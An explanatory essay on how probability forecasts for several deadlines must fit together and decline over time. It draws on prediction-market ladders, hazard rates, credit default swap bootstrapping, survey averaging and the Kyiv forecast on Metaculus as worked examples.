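# Consistency of forecasts across deadlines and as time passes

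## When are forecasts for different dates consistent?

A deadline forecast is the probability that an event happens by a stated calendar date. Traders on prediction markets make such forecasts about wars and ceasefires, and survey organisers ask AI researchers how likely it is that machines will be able to do all the work people do by a given year. Someone who has a forecast for 2028 will usually also have forecasts for 2030 and 2040. Each of these probabilities limits the others, and all of them must change in a definite way as time passes without the event happening. Some of these limits follow from logic alone, so anyone can check them without knowing anything about the event.

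### One event, three deadlines

Take the first fusion plant to deliver electricity to a public grid, and suppose a forecaster gives it 10% by 2028, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. (The numbers are invented, and "by 2028" means by the end of that year.) Behind the three answers lies a single unknown, the arrival time: the date on which the event happens, which may be never. Call it T. The cumulative distribution is the curve F that gives, for every date t, the probability that the event has happened by then:

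F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

The forecaster has given only three points on this curve. The survival probability, S(t) = 1 − F(t), is the probability that the event has not happened by date t, so here it is 90%, 80% and 40% at the three dates. The median date is when F reaches 50%. Since F is 20% at the end of 2030 and 60% at the end of 2040, the median falls somewhere from 2031 to 2040, and the three numbers do not narrow it further.

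Polymarket, a prediction market, has many real forecasts of this kind. Each contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens by a deadline, so its price can be read as a probability. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) collects sets of contracts on the same question with different deadlines, which it calls deadline ladders. On February 21, 2026, the contract for a United States strike on Iran by February 28 traded at 0.20, the one for March 31 at 0.63 and the one for December 31 at 0.75. The survival probabilities were therefore 0.80, 0.37 and 0.25, and the median date fell in March. The strike came on February 28, and all three contracts paid out.

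### The ordering rule

Every possible future in which the fusion plant is running by the end of 2028 is also a future in which it has started by the end of 2030. The later deadline covers all the same cases and adds some of its own, namely the ones in which the plant starts in 2029 or 2030:

F(2030) = F(2028) + P(the event happens in 2029 or 2030)

The last term is a probability and cannot be negative, so F(2030) cannot be lower than F(2028). More generally, the probability must not fall as the deadline moves later. This ordering rule is a special case of one that Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) state in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*: if claim P implies claim Q, the forecast for P must not exceed the forecast for Q.

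Now suppose a second forecaster gets the order wrong and says 40% by 2028 and 30% by 2030. Suppose also that this forecaster will trade at those odds in either direction, buying or selling a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens by 2028 for 40 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it happens by 2030 for 30 cents. A trader sells the forecaster the 2028 ticket and buys the 2030 ticket from the forecaster. The forecaster's account then looks like this:

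| When the event happens | 2028 ticket, bought for 40 cents | 2030 ticket, sold for 30 cents | Forecaster's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | +60 cents | −70 cents | −10 cents |
| In 2029 or 2030 | −40 cents | −70 cents | −$1.10 |
| Later, or never | −40 cents | +30 cents | −10 cents |

The three rows cover every possible outcome, so the forecaster loses on the pair whatever happens, despite thinking both trades were fair. If the prices had been 30 cents for the earlier deadline and 40 cents for the later one, the same two trades would have been an ordinary gamble, leaving the forecaster 10 cents ahead in the top and bottom rows and 90 cents behind in the middle row.

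Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey and sets out two theorems. Betting odds that break the axioms of probability always allow a Dutch book, and, with some restrictions on the bets, odds that obey the axioms never do. Christensen (1996) illustrates the argument with a person who believes P more strongly than "P or Q". This is the mistake above, with P as "it happens by 2028" and Q as "it happens in 2029 or 2030".

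People disagree about how much this argument proves. A forecaster can decline to bet, and a clumsy trader might take the opposite side of both trades, which would guarantee the forecaster a profit of at least 10 cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek named this reverse case the Czech book. Whether the forecaster actually loses money therefore depends on whether they bet and with whom. Critics also note that a sensible person can hold inconsistent beliefs when the logical link between two claims is very hard to see. These objections do little to defend a forecaster who has said 40% and 30%, because the link between the two deadlines is obvious, and the subtraction above gives a probability of minus 10% for 2029 and 2030 without any mention of bets.

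The betting argument is still useful for measuring how bad a violation is. Paleka and colleagues imagine a market maker who starts with the forecaster's probabilities as prices and adjusts them as a trader buys and sells. Their measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. A forecaster who gives 40% by 2028 and 30% by 2030 scores about 0.011, just above the 0.01 at which they count a check as failed. A forecaster who gives 11% and 1% for the same dates scores about 0.057, even though the gap is also ten points, because a ten-point error matters more when the probabilities are small.

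Where people can make this trade for real money, violations are rare. Fan and colleagues found a later deadline priced more than two cents below an earlier one on only 0.6% of 12,573 ladder-days (one ladder on one day). Language models have done much worse. Paleka and colleagues tested o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, on pairs of questions in which one implies the other, asking each question separately. It failed on 27% of the pairs built from forecasting sites and 18% of those built from news articles. Not all of those pairs are about deadlines, and the model is now old.

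### Which questions the rule covers

The ordering rule applies to questions about whether an event will happen by a fixed date. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) gives the template "Will event E occur by deadline D?" Three other forms of question look similar but behave differently.

Some questions ask about a fixed date, such as "Will the plant be running on December 31, 2030?" or "Will the governing party win the election on June 2?" A plant that runs in 2028 may have shut by 2030, so forecasts of 40% for the earlier date and 30% for the later one are consistent. Elections in two different years are separate events, and winning one does not imply winning the other. When an event's date is set in advance, only the outcome has to be forecast. Fan and colleagues compared unscheduled conflicts and ceasefires with 51 scheduled central-bank rate decisions. One day ahead, the price was on the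 correct side of 0.5 for all 51 decisions, but for only 56% of the geopolitical events. Central-bank decisions are probably easier to predict for other reasons too, so the fixed date probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Some forecasts use a rolling window, such as "in the next ten years", whose deadline depends on the date of the forecast. On any single day it works like a fixed deadline, and the chance within five years cannot exceed the chance within ten. At the end of 2026, "the next ten years" runs to the end of 2036, and at the end of 2030 it runs to the end of 2040. Someone who answers 30% both times has given forecasts for two different deadlines. The ordering rule does not connect them, because it compares forecasts made on the same information.

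It is easy to confuse a forecast for a rolling window with one for a fixed date, and doing so can produce false alarms. Suppose a reader wants to know whether an event will happen within seven days and looks at the first Polymarket contract that expires at least seven days from now. That contract also pays if the event happens after the seventh day but before the deadline, so its price overstates the seven-day probability. When Fan and colleagues treated a price of 0.5 or more as a warning, the event followed within seven days only 24.1% of the time. When they instead worked out the seven-day probability from all the contracts with different deadlines, 44.5% of the warnings were right. This method caught only 18.8% of the events, compared with 43.5% for the single contract, so a reader more concerned about missed events than false alarms might still prefer the single contract.

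The remaining form of question replaces the date with another event, as in "Will fusion power reach a grid before a human being lands on Mars?" The timing of both events is unknown, and the answer depends on which happens first. A forecaster can say 70% whether they believe that both will happen in the 2030s or that both are two centuries away. The ordering rule doesn't apply because the question contains no date.

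The four forms also change differently as time passes. If the event doesn't happen and there is no other news, a forecast for a fixed deadline falls, while a forecast about the outcome on a fixed date stays the same. A rolling-window forecast or a "before some other event" forecast can rise or fall.

Even between two fixed deadlines, the rule holds only if both questions define the event and the deadline in the same way. One question in Paleka and colleagues' data is titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?", but its detailed rules accept a landing up to December 31, 2030, a year later than the title implies. A forecaster who follows the detailed rules for this question but the title of a neighbouring one could appear to break the ordering rule even if their beliefs are consistent.

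### The curve need not reach 100%

Nothing obliges F to climb all the way to 100%, however late the deadline, because the event may never happen. It helps to split the forecast in two, as Fan and colleagues do for their ladders. Let π be the probability that the event ever happens, and let G(t) be the probability that it has happened by t if it happens at all. Then

F(t) = π × G(t)

Their π covers only the period up to the last deadline on the ladder. For Iran, that deadline was December 31. Its price was 0.75, and the price for February 28 was 0.20. Traders therefore put the probability of a strike within the week at 0.20/0.75, or about 27%, assuming there would be one that year.

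The split matters for anyone who reports a median date. Suppose three people agree that if fusion power ever reaches a grid, there is an even chance that it will have done so by 2040. The first is certain that it will happen eventually, so their median date is 2040. The second gives it a 60% chance of ever happening, which makes 30% by 2040. This person's curve reaches 50% only when G has risen to five sixths, perhaps decades later. The third gives it a 45% chance of ever happening, so the curve levels off below one half and there is no median date. All three agree completely about timing, but a survey that asked each of them for the year of even odds would record a sharp disagreement. (An average arrival date has no finite value if there is any chance, however small, that the event never happens.) Medians can be missing in practice too. Fan and colleagues took 50 events that did happen and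 looked for the first deadline priced at 0.5 or higher on the day before. Eight of the events had no such deadline.

The ordering rule also applies to "ever", which is the latest possible deadline. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance of happening by 2040 but a 50% chance of ever happening has made the same error as the forecaster with 40% and 30%.

Some standard formulas implicitly rule out "never". Nechepurenko models the wait for an event with S(τ) = e^(−λτ), where τ is the time elapsed and λ is a constant rate of arrival. S approaches zero as τ grows, which means the event is certain to happen eventually. This hardly matters for a market that closes in a few months, but over a century it would be a strong claim that nobody had argued for. Nechepurenko also estimates λ from markets that resolved Yes, and a rate estimated only from events that happened is closer to describing G than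 F.

### How little the rule rules out

A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance by 2028, 10% by 2030 and 99% by 2040 satisfies the ordering rule. These forecasts imply that the event has no chance of happening in 2029 or 2030 but is almost certain to happen by 2040. That would be bizarre for fusion power but might be about right for a space probe due to reach its target in 2035, and the rule allows it in both cases. A forecaster who answers 50% for every deadline from next week to the year 3000 also satisfies the rule.

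Paleka and colleagues similarly note that a forecaster can pass several of their tests by answering 50% to everything. They also measured how strongly consistency correlated with accuracy across various language models. For the check that generalises the ordering rule, the correlation was 0.51 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.21 on questions from news articles. For a check on conditional probabilities (the chance of one thing given another), the correlations were much higher, at 0.92 and 0.71. I would not rely on the exact figures, because they tested only a small set of models and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

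Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, ran an earlier, similar test on quantities instead of probabilities. They asked for figures that can only rise or only fall over time, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. GPT-4 strongly violated the required order on 16% of 50 such questions, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo did so on 42%. Failing such a test is good evidence against a forecaster. Fluri and colleagues warn that passing does not prove a forecaster reliable, and that better models should not be trusted completely just because they pass simple checks.

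Polymarket's prices for different deadlines are almost always in order, yet they carry little information about when an event will happen. Fan and colleagues estimate that only about one eighth of the information in the prices concerned when an event would happen, and the rest concerned whether it would. On January 14, the contract for a strike on Iran by January 31 reached 0.78, but no strike came by that date. One day before the actual strike, the contract for a strike by February 28 had fallen to 0.07.

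The conditions above apply to forecasts made on a single day. Forecasts of one event made on successive days should form a martingale, which means that today's forecast equals the average of tomorrow's possible values, weighted by their probabilities. For example, the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads is 25% before the first toss. After that toss, it is equally likely to be 50% or zero, which averages to 25%.

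## What do several deadlines imply about each period?

Someone who gives forecasts for several deadlines also implies a forecast for each period between them, usually without working it out. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening within one year, 40% within four years and 70% within ten. Subtracting 10 from 40 gives the chance today that the event happens in years two to four, which is 30%. If the first year passes without the event, that figure no longer applies, because it was a share of all possible futures, including the 10% in which the event happened in the first year.

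The period probability is the chance that the event happens between two dates, given that it has not happened by the earlier one. If a is the earlier date and b the later one, then

period probability = (F(b) − F(a)) / (1 − F(a))

In 90 of 100 equally likely futures, the event doesn't happen in the first year. It happens during the next three years in 30 of those 90, so if it hasn't happened by the end of year one, its chance of happening by the end of year four is 33.3%. In the 60 futures where it hasn't happened by then, it happens by year ten in 30, a chance of 50%.

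### Comparing periods of different lengths

The 33.3% covers three years and the 50% covers six, so they can't be compared directly. Risks compound, so dividing each figure by its number of years is misleading. It gives 11.1% and 8.3% a year, which wrongly suggests that the risk drops by a quarter after year four. *Credit Spreads and CDS Valuation*, a teaching text on corporate debt, gives the example of a company with a 2.5% chance of defaulting in each year that it reaches. Its chance of defaulting within five years is 11.89%, which is less than five times 2.5% (12.5%), because a company that defaulted in year two cannot default again in year five. For the same reason, the chance at the start that it will default in year five is 2.26%, although a company that reaches year five still has a 2.5% chance of defaulting that year.

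The hazard rate avoids this problem. It is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Over a very short time Δ, a hazard rate of h multiplies the survival probability by 1 − hΔ. Multiplying many such factors together, and letting Δ shrink, gives

S(b) = S(a) × exp(−∫ h(t) dt), with the integral running from a to b

Taking logarithms and dividing by the length of the period gives the average hazard rate:

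average hazard rate = −ln(S(b)/S(a)) / (b − a)

*Reduced-Form Models*, a textbook chapter on pricing default risk, gives the same relation for a single moment, where the hazard rate is minus the slope of the logarithm of the survival probability. The results for the 10/40/70 forecaster are as follows.

| Period | Survival probability at the start | Survival probability at the end | Period probability | Average hazard rate per year |
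|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100% | 90% | 10% | 0.105 |
| Years 2 to 4 | 90% | 60% | 33.3% | 0.135 |
| Years 5 to 10 | 60% | 30% | 50% | 0.116 |

So this forecaster thinks the risk is roughly steady, even though the raw answers rise by 10 points a year for four years and then by only 5 points a year. The rise slows mainly because the event is more likely to have happened already by the later years.

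The small peak in the middle means little, because people round their answers and hazard rates are sensitive to rounding. If the forecaster had said 35% within four years, the last two rates would have been 0.108 and 0.129, and the hazard would have risen throughout. If the answer had been 45%, they would have been 0.164 and 0.101.

### Lists that are in order but make little sense

A forecaster might say 30% within one year, 32% within four and 80% within ten. These forecasts pass the ordering rule and don't look odd at a glance. But the period probabilities are 30%, 2.9% and 70.6%, and the yearly hazard rates are about 0.357, 0.010 and 0.204. The forecasts therefore imply that the hazard rate drops almost to zero after the first year, stays there for three years, and then rises to about twenty times that low level.

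There may be a reason for this. If the forecaster can't name one, they probably answered the three questions separately, without considering years two to four. Which answer to change can't be determined from the calculation, so the forecaster has to choose. Someone who stands by 30% and 80%, and sees no reason for the risk to vary between those dates, should say about 54% within four years. If they instead stand by 32% within four years, and think the risk is even over that time, they should say about 9% within one.

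### When the risk really is uneven

Risk is most clearly uneven over time when a decision is scheduled. If a court will rule on a law on June 10, all the chance of its striking the law down falls on that day, so forecasts that it will do so by May 31 and by June 9 should be equally close to zero. An average hazard rate for June would wrongly spread that day's risk over the whole month.

Seasons have a similar effect. The Atlantic hurricane season runs from June to November, so a forecaster in early December should give a hurricane in Florida almost the same small probability by the end of January as by the end of May, and a much higher one by the end of the following November. The hazard rate should stay near zero until June and then rise sharply.

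Deadlines can also push the risk towards the end of a period. *Decay Functions*, a blog post on building an automated forecaster, gives the example of a negotiation over the United States debt ceiling, in which both sides gain by holding out. The post suggests that 10% of the probability of a deal might fall in the first eleven months, 35% in the final two weeks before the last day, and 55% on the last day itself. If the overall chance of a deal is 70%, only 7% falls in the first eleven months. If there is still no deal by the last day, the chance of one that day is 56%. A ceasefire has the opposite pattern, since it is most likely to collapse in its first days or weeks. The post assumes a constant hazard unless a question has a clear structure of this kind. That seems sensible, though its author was still checking whether such adjustments improved forecasts.

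A technology that must pass through stages has a rising hazard rate even if no single stage does. Suppose construction of a fusion plant can start only after a prototype has worked, and each step has a constant hazard rate of 0.2 a year and so takes five years on average. The chance of a working plant is then 1.8% within one year, 19% within four and 59% within ten. The average yearly hazard rate is 0.018 in the first year, 0.065 over the next three and 0.115 over the last six. The rate is low at first because the prototype probably isn't finished, and it climbs towards 0.2 as the prototype becomes more likely to be finished.

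Market prices can also imply very uneven risk across periods. Polymarket's prices for a strike on Iran were 0.20 by the end of February, 0.63 by the end of March and 0.75 by the end of December. These imply a hazard rate of about 3.2% a day for the last week of February, 2.5% a day for March and 0.14% a day for the rest of the year. The roughly 17-fold drop after March is reasonable for a military threat that a government either carries out soon or abandons.

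### Default probabilities from contracts of different lengths

Credit analysts make this calculation routinely. They start from the credit default swap, a contract that works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly fee, quoted as a percentage of the insured sum, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. Suppose the hazard rate is a constant λ and lenders get back a share R of their money after a default. Each year the seller then expects to pay out about λ × (1 − R) of the insured sum, so a fair fee s is equal to that, and

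λ = s / (1 − R)

In an example from the investment bank Lehman Brothers (2003), the fee is 1.5% a year on a company whose lenders would recover half their money if it defaulted. The hazard rate is therefore 3% a year, which gives the company a 97.04% chance of surviving one year and a 94.18% chance of surviving two.

The fee usually depends on the length of the contract, in which case a single hazard rate cannot explain all the fees. Analysts then start with the shortest contract and work towards longer ones, which they call bootstrapping. The one-year fee fixes the hazard rate for year one. The two-year fee depends on the rates for both years, but since the first is already known, only one rate for year two makes the seller's expected payments equal to the expected fees, after adjusting for interest. The three-year fee then gives the rate for year three, and so on. The result is the cumulative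 distribution, which analysts call the term structure of default probabilities.

Le Nezet (2020), in *Credit Curve Bootstrapping*, did this for two American companies using fees from May 27, 2014. A one-year contract on the drug maker Pfizer cost 0.03% a year, and a five-year contract cost 0.28% a year. Contracts of the same lengths on the struggling electronics retailer RadioShack cost 64.05% and 48.94% a year.

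| Period | RadioShack: survival probability at the end | RadioShack: hazard rate per year | Pfizer: survival probability at the end | Pfizer: hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 34.18% | 107.37% | 99.95% | 0.05% |
| Year 2 | 15.38% | 79.84% | 99.70% | 0.25% |
| Year 3 | 10.22% | 40.91% | 99.25% | 0.45% |
| Year 4 | 8.45% | 18.95% | 98.59% | 0.66% |
| Year 5 | 6.95% | 19.61% | 97.65% | 0.96% |
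| Years 6 and 7 | 5.66% | 10.22% | 94.92% | 1.42% |
| Years 8 to 10 | 4.39% | 8.51% | 89.69% | 1.89% |

A hazard rate can exceed 100% because it is a rate per year, not a probability. A company that faced a rate of 107% for a full year would have a 66% chance of defaulting in that year. RadioShack's rate then falls steeply. Le Nezet attributes this to investors expecting trouble soon and thinking that a company already in such a bad state had room to improve if it survived. Pfizer's rate rises for ten years because a very safe company has more room to get worse.

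After year ten, Pfizer's hazard rate goes to 1.14%, then 1.56%, then 0.95%. Investors probably had no such pattern in mind. The fee was 0.63% for fifteen years, 0.68% for twenty and 0.66% for thirty, and these small differences are enough to produce the swings, as rounding is for the 10/40/70 forecaster. Thin trading may add to the noise. Pan and Singleton observe that trading in corporate default swaps has concentrated on the five-year contract, whereas swaps on government debt have traded actively at several lengths from one to ten years.

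The ordering rule also limits how steeply fees can fall as contracts get longer, because a hazard rate cannot be negative (Lehman Brothers 2001). In practice this limit is loose, and even RadioShack's fees stayed within it.

However, the prices behind the table include a risk premium, because the seller of a default swap wants payment for bearing the risk on top of the expected loss. The table therefore shouldn't be read as what investors really expected. According to Lehman Brothers' 2003 guide, real-world default probabilities are generally much lower than those implied by prices, partly because of imbalances between supply and demand. Hull, Predescu and White found in *Bond prices, default probabilities and risk premiums* that for a seven-year A-rated bond, the average default probability implied by the price was almost ten times the one calculated from historical data. If half of RadioShack's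 hazard rate in year one were premium, its chance of defaulting within the year would be 42% instead of 66%. The premium may also vary with the length of the contract, which would distort the shape of the curve as well as its height. Survey answers include no such premium, because nobody is paying the respondents to carry a risk.

### Between and beyond the stated dates

The 10/40/70 forecaster has not said how likely the event is within seven years or within thirty, so any figure for those dates comes partly from a rule for filling the gaps. The simplest rule draws a straight line between the stated points, which gives 55% within seven years. Another keeps the hazard rate constant between them, which gives 58%. Luo's *Bootstrapping default probability curves* compares both rules for default swaps, along with a third that fills in missing fees before calculating any probabilities.

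If the cumulative probability rises in a straight line, the hazard rate rises too. On a line from 40% in year four to 70% in year ten, it doubles from 0.083 to 0.167 a year. *Decay Functions* says that under a constant hazard, a quarter of the time uses up roughly a quarter of the probability. This is close enough when the probability is small. But if the chance over ten years is 70%, a constant hazard puts 45 points in the first five years and only 25 in the last five.

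Other methods fit one smooth curve to all the answers. A Weibull curve has a hazard rate proportional to a power of the elapsed time, so it can rise throughout or fall throughout. A gamma curve describes, among other things, the total waiting time for a series of stages like the prototype and the plant. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, counts the fitting of a continuous curve to each respondent's three answers among the steps that require judgement. Here is how much that judgement matters for the 10/40/70 forecaster:

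| Curve | Within 2 years | Within 7 years | Within 20 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard between dates, with the last rate continued | 21% | 58% | 91% | 97% |
| Weibull | 20% | 58% | 93% | 98% |
| Gamma | 20% | 58% | 93% | 98% |
| Weibull with a 20% chance that the event never happens | 21% | 59% | 79% | 80% |

Between the stated dates the curves hardly differ. Beyond them, everything depends on whether the event might never happen. The ordinary Weibull and gamma curves assume that it must happen eventually, and they miss the forecaster's own answers by up to about two points. The Weibull curve that levels off at 80% comes within a fifth of a point of all three answers. That is no evidence for the 80% ceiling, because rounding could easily account for the difference, but the forecaster's answers plainly do not rule it out. The only way to find out is to ask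 about a much later date, or about "ever". (Extending the straight line would be worse still, since it reaches 100% in year sixteen.)

The choice of curve also matters more when the dates are far apart. Without the four-year answer, a constant hazard between years one and ten would give 38% within four years and a straight line would give 30%. If the event depends on a vote in year six, any smooth curve could be badly wrong.

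### Averaging makes the hazard fall

Suppose Ann and Ben both think an event has a constant hazard rate, but Ann thinks it is 5% a year and Ben thinks it is 30%. A survey organiser averages their probabilities for each deadline and then works out what the averages imply about each period.

| Deadline | Ann | Ben | Average | Hazard rate implied by the average, since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
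| 5 years | 22% | 78% | 50% | 13.8% a year |
| 10 years | 39% | 95% | 67% | 8.5% a year |
| 20 years | 63% | 99.8% | 81.5% | 5.7% a year |

The group appears to believe that the danger is greatest now and will fade, which neither of its members believes. The cause is the way the two forecasts combine. At any date, the group's hazard rate is an average of Ann's and Ben's, weighted by the survival probability that each gives for that date:

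h(t) = w(t) × 5% + (1 − w(t)) × 30%, where w(t) = S_Ann(t) / (S_Ann(t) + S_Ben(t))

At the start the weights are equal and the group's rate is 17.5%. Ben puts the chance that the event is still to come by year ten at 5%, and Ann puts it at 61%, so Ann's view then gets 92% of the weight and the group's rate is 6.9%. The rate falls at a speed of w × (1 − w) × (30% − 5%)², so it falls whenever the two disagree, and faster the more they disagree. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) shows in general that, with two constant hazards, the combined rate always falls and approaches the lower of the two.

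The combined hazard can still fall at first even if one forecaster expects the risk to grow. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) combines a constant hazard with a rising one, and the combined hazard falls before it rises.

Engineers have found the same effect in machines. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes the statistician Frank Proschan's study of the times between failures on several aircraft. The data for each plane were compatible with a constant failure rate. When he pooled the planes, a test designed to detect falling rates rejected a single constant rate for all of them (p = 0.007). Most of the short intervals came from planes with high failure rates, and most of the long ones from reliable planes. According to *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), a fleet of disk drives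 that mixes models with different constant failure rates will likewise seem to suffer from early failures, even though no single drive becomes safer with age.

A collection of AI timelines, now some years old, shows the pattern mildly. Atkinson fitted a gamma curve to each published forecast of artificial general intelligence and combined the curves using a geometric mean of the odds instead of a plain average. The combined curve reached 10% in 2024, 50% in 2043 and 90% in 2104, which implies a hazard rate of about 3.1% a year up to 2043 and 2.6% a year after it. The fall could come from disagreement between the forecasts, from forecasters who each expected the risk to decline, or from the curves and the method of combining them. We can't tell which from the three combined dates. To learn what forecasters think about a particular decade, a reader should work out each person's hazard rate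 for that decade before comparing them.

The combined curve alone is not enough to distinguish between the explanations. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) makes this point about human deaths. The death rate of young children could fall with age because each child becomes safer or because the frailest die first, and the survival curve would be the same. RadioShack's falling hazard rate could also be explained either way. Investors may have expected the company to recover if it survived, as Le Nezet suggests, or they may have disagreed about how much trouble it was already in.

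## Why does a deadline forecast fall when nothing happens?

Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, gave a 69% chance that Kyiv would fall by April 1. The blogger Scott Alexander reported this figure in *Ukraine Warcasting*, along with the forecast's high of 90% on the first day of the war. Two weeks later, *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) reported that the forecast was down to 14%, and *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) reported 2%. It had dropped almost every day, which bothered Alexander because forecasters who could see the trend should have gone straight to the lower number. If a share price fell for twenty days in a row, some investor would spot the pattern by about the tenth day and sell, and the rest of the fall would come at once.

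Alexander wondered whether Metaculus's average was slow because it still contained old predictions, but prices on Polymarket, which don't have this lag, showed a similar pattern. He also considered that forecasters were too stubborn, or too easily swayed by Ukrainian propaganda. One of his readers then offered an explanation that involves no mistake. The probability that a single atom of radioactive iodine-131 will have decayed by April 1 falls every day that the atom doesn't decay, and jumps to 100% if it does.

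### Thirty percent over an empty year

Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening within twelve months, and its hazard rate is constant. The chance that it happens in a given half of the year, if it hasn't already happened, is then 16.3%, because the chance that it happens in neither half is 0.837 × 0.837, or 0.70. If six months pass without the event, only the second half is left, so the forecast should fall to 16.3%. After eleven months without the event it should be 2.9%, and at the deadline it reaches zero. This decline is called time decay, and it occurs even when the only news is that the event hasn't happened.

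The forecaster can work all of this out on the first day. To see why 30% is still the right answer then, consider where the forecast could stand after six months. There is a 16.3% chance that the event has happened and the forecast is 100%, and an 83.7% chance that it hasn't and the forecast is 16.3%. The average is

0.163 × 1 + 0.837 × 0.163 = 0.30

A forecaster who started at 16.3% to anticipate the decline would ignore the chance that the event happens in the first half of the year.

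Over a single day, the forecast has about a 99.9% chance of falling by 0.07 percentage points and about a 0.1% chance of rising by 70 points.

Knowing that the price will probably fall doesn't give a trader an expected profit. Suppose a trader sells a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if the event happens, and plans to buy it back a month later. In 97.1% of cases, the price falls to 27.9 cents and the trader makes 2.1 cents. In the other 2.9%, the event happens and the trader loses 70 cents, so the expected profit is zero. Currency traders call this the peso problem, because Mexican deposits paid more interest than American ones for years and seemed to offer an easy profit until Mexico devalued the peso.

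None of this depends on a constant hazard. Let p be today's forecast, q the chance that the event happens before the next forecast, and p′ the next forecast if it doesn't. Every future in which the event beats the deadline either has it happening before the next forecast or has it happening later, so

p = q × 1 + (1 − q) × p′

and therefore

p′ = (p − q) / (1 − q)

This is lower than p whenever q is above zero and p is below one. The forecast will most likely fall, but its average change is zero, so it is a martingale. If other news may also arrive, p′ is the average of the forecasts that news could lead to, and some of those may be higher than p.

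The balance holds for probabilities but not for other scales. If a 20% forecast is equally likely to move to 10% or 30%, the average probability stays at 20%, but the average log-odds (the natural logarithm of the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) drops from −1.39 to −1.52. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, an analysis of Metaculus forecasts, proves the general result. It matters when looking for drift in a chart of log-odds.

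A steady rise can also occur without any forecasting mistake. Another comment there gives the example of a company whose shares trade at $100 when a buyer offers $200. The price might jump to $170 and then rise slowly towards $200 as the closing date approaches, because each day without bad news leaves less time for the deal to collapse. If the deal does collapse, the price drops back to about $100.

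### Can a forecaster be certain of a fall?

Alan Hájek turned time decay into a paradox. A cable technician will certainly come between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., but you have no idea when. You can bet at even odds on the morning or the afternoon. However early he comes, there will be some moment after 8 when he hasn't arrived and the afternoon looks more likely than the morning. So you know now that you will later prefer the afternoon bet, which seems a good reason to choose it now.

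In the cable guy paradox, he is equally likely to arrive at any time between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and you bet on morning or afternoon. You know that if you wait through part of the morning without him arriving, you will prefer the afternoon bet. Kierland, Monton and Ruhmkorff (2008), in *Avoiding Certain Frustration, Reflection, and the Cable Guy Paradox*, agree with Hájek that this is no reason to choose the afternoon at the start. For any fixed time, the chance you expect to give a morning arrival then is still one half on average. For example, there is a one-in-four chance that he arrives by 10 a.m., in which case the morning bet wins. Otherwise, the chance of a morning arrival falls to one third, because two of the six remaining hours are before noon. Weighted by the probability of each case, the average is one half.

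Kierland and colleagues argue that certainty about the size of the fall is what would matter, even if you didn't know when it would happen. If you knew that your forecast of a morning arrival was going to drop to 40% at some point, you should already be below 50%. But you don't know that, because the forecast reaches 40% only if he hasn't come by 9:20, and there is a one in six chance that he will have.

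The same reasoning limits how predictably any sound forecast can move. A forecast of p has at most a (1 − p)/(1 − q) chance of ever falling as low as q, and at most a p/q chance of ever climbing as high as q. So a 30% forecast has at most a 78% chance of ever falling to 10%, and at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 60%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses such limits in relation to fears of an AI catastrophe. Someone who thinks the danger is small but depends on a technology that will probably arrive can expect to grow more worried at first. With an 80% chance that the technology arrives and a 10% risk if it does, the overall risk is 8%, and it will probably rise to 10% but can't predictably rise much further.

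### The shape of the decline

With a constant hazard, a forecaster needs only the starting forecast p and the share of the original period that is left:

forecast now = 1 − (1 − p)^(time left / original time)

A 30% forecast falls in close to a straight line, while a high forecast falls slowly at first and then steeply. A 90% forecast over twelve months is still 68% after six months, then 44% after nine and 17% after eleven. The forecast p falls at a rate of h × (1 − p), where h is the hazard rate, so it falls slowly while p is near one. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so the iodine forecast would have gone from 94% on February 28 to 79% on March 14 and 61% on March 21, rather than falling in the roughly straight line that Alexander's reader described.

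A forecast can rationally fall steadily as time passes, but elapsed time explains only part of the fall in the Kyiv forecast. By the formula, a constant hazard would have lowered the forecast from 69% on February 28 to 48% on March 14. The actual forecast on March 14 was 14%, so elapsed time explains about 21 of the 55 points. The rest must have come from the news, from a belief that the danger was greatest in the first days, or from a slow correction of an early mistake.

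How a forecast falls depends on how the hazard changes over time. Each forecast in the table starts at 30% for the next twelve months. The rising hazard is proportional to the square of the elapsed time, and the falling hazard to the elapsed time to the power −2/3. In the last column, the outcome depends entirely on one decision due in month eight.

| Months without the event | Constant hazard | Rising hazard | Falling hazard | One decision in month 8 |
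|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 23.5% | 29.6% | 12.4% | 30% |
| 6 | 16.3% | 26.8% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 9 | 8.5% | 18.6% | 3.2% | 0% |
| 11 | 2.9% | 7.9% | 1.0% | 0% |

The debt-ceiling negotiation in *Decay Functions* has a steeply rising hazard, so eleven months without a deal lower the forecast only from 70% to 68%. For a ceasefire with a 40% chance of collapse within a year, *Decay Functions* suggests that the forecast might be 10% or lower after six quiet months. A constant hazard would give 22.5%. A forecast of 10% implies that five sixths of the year's risk lay in the first half, which is plausible for a ceasefire but needs evidence about ceasefires to support it.

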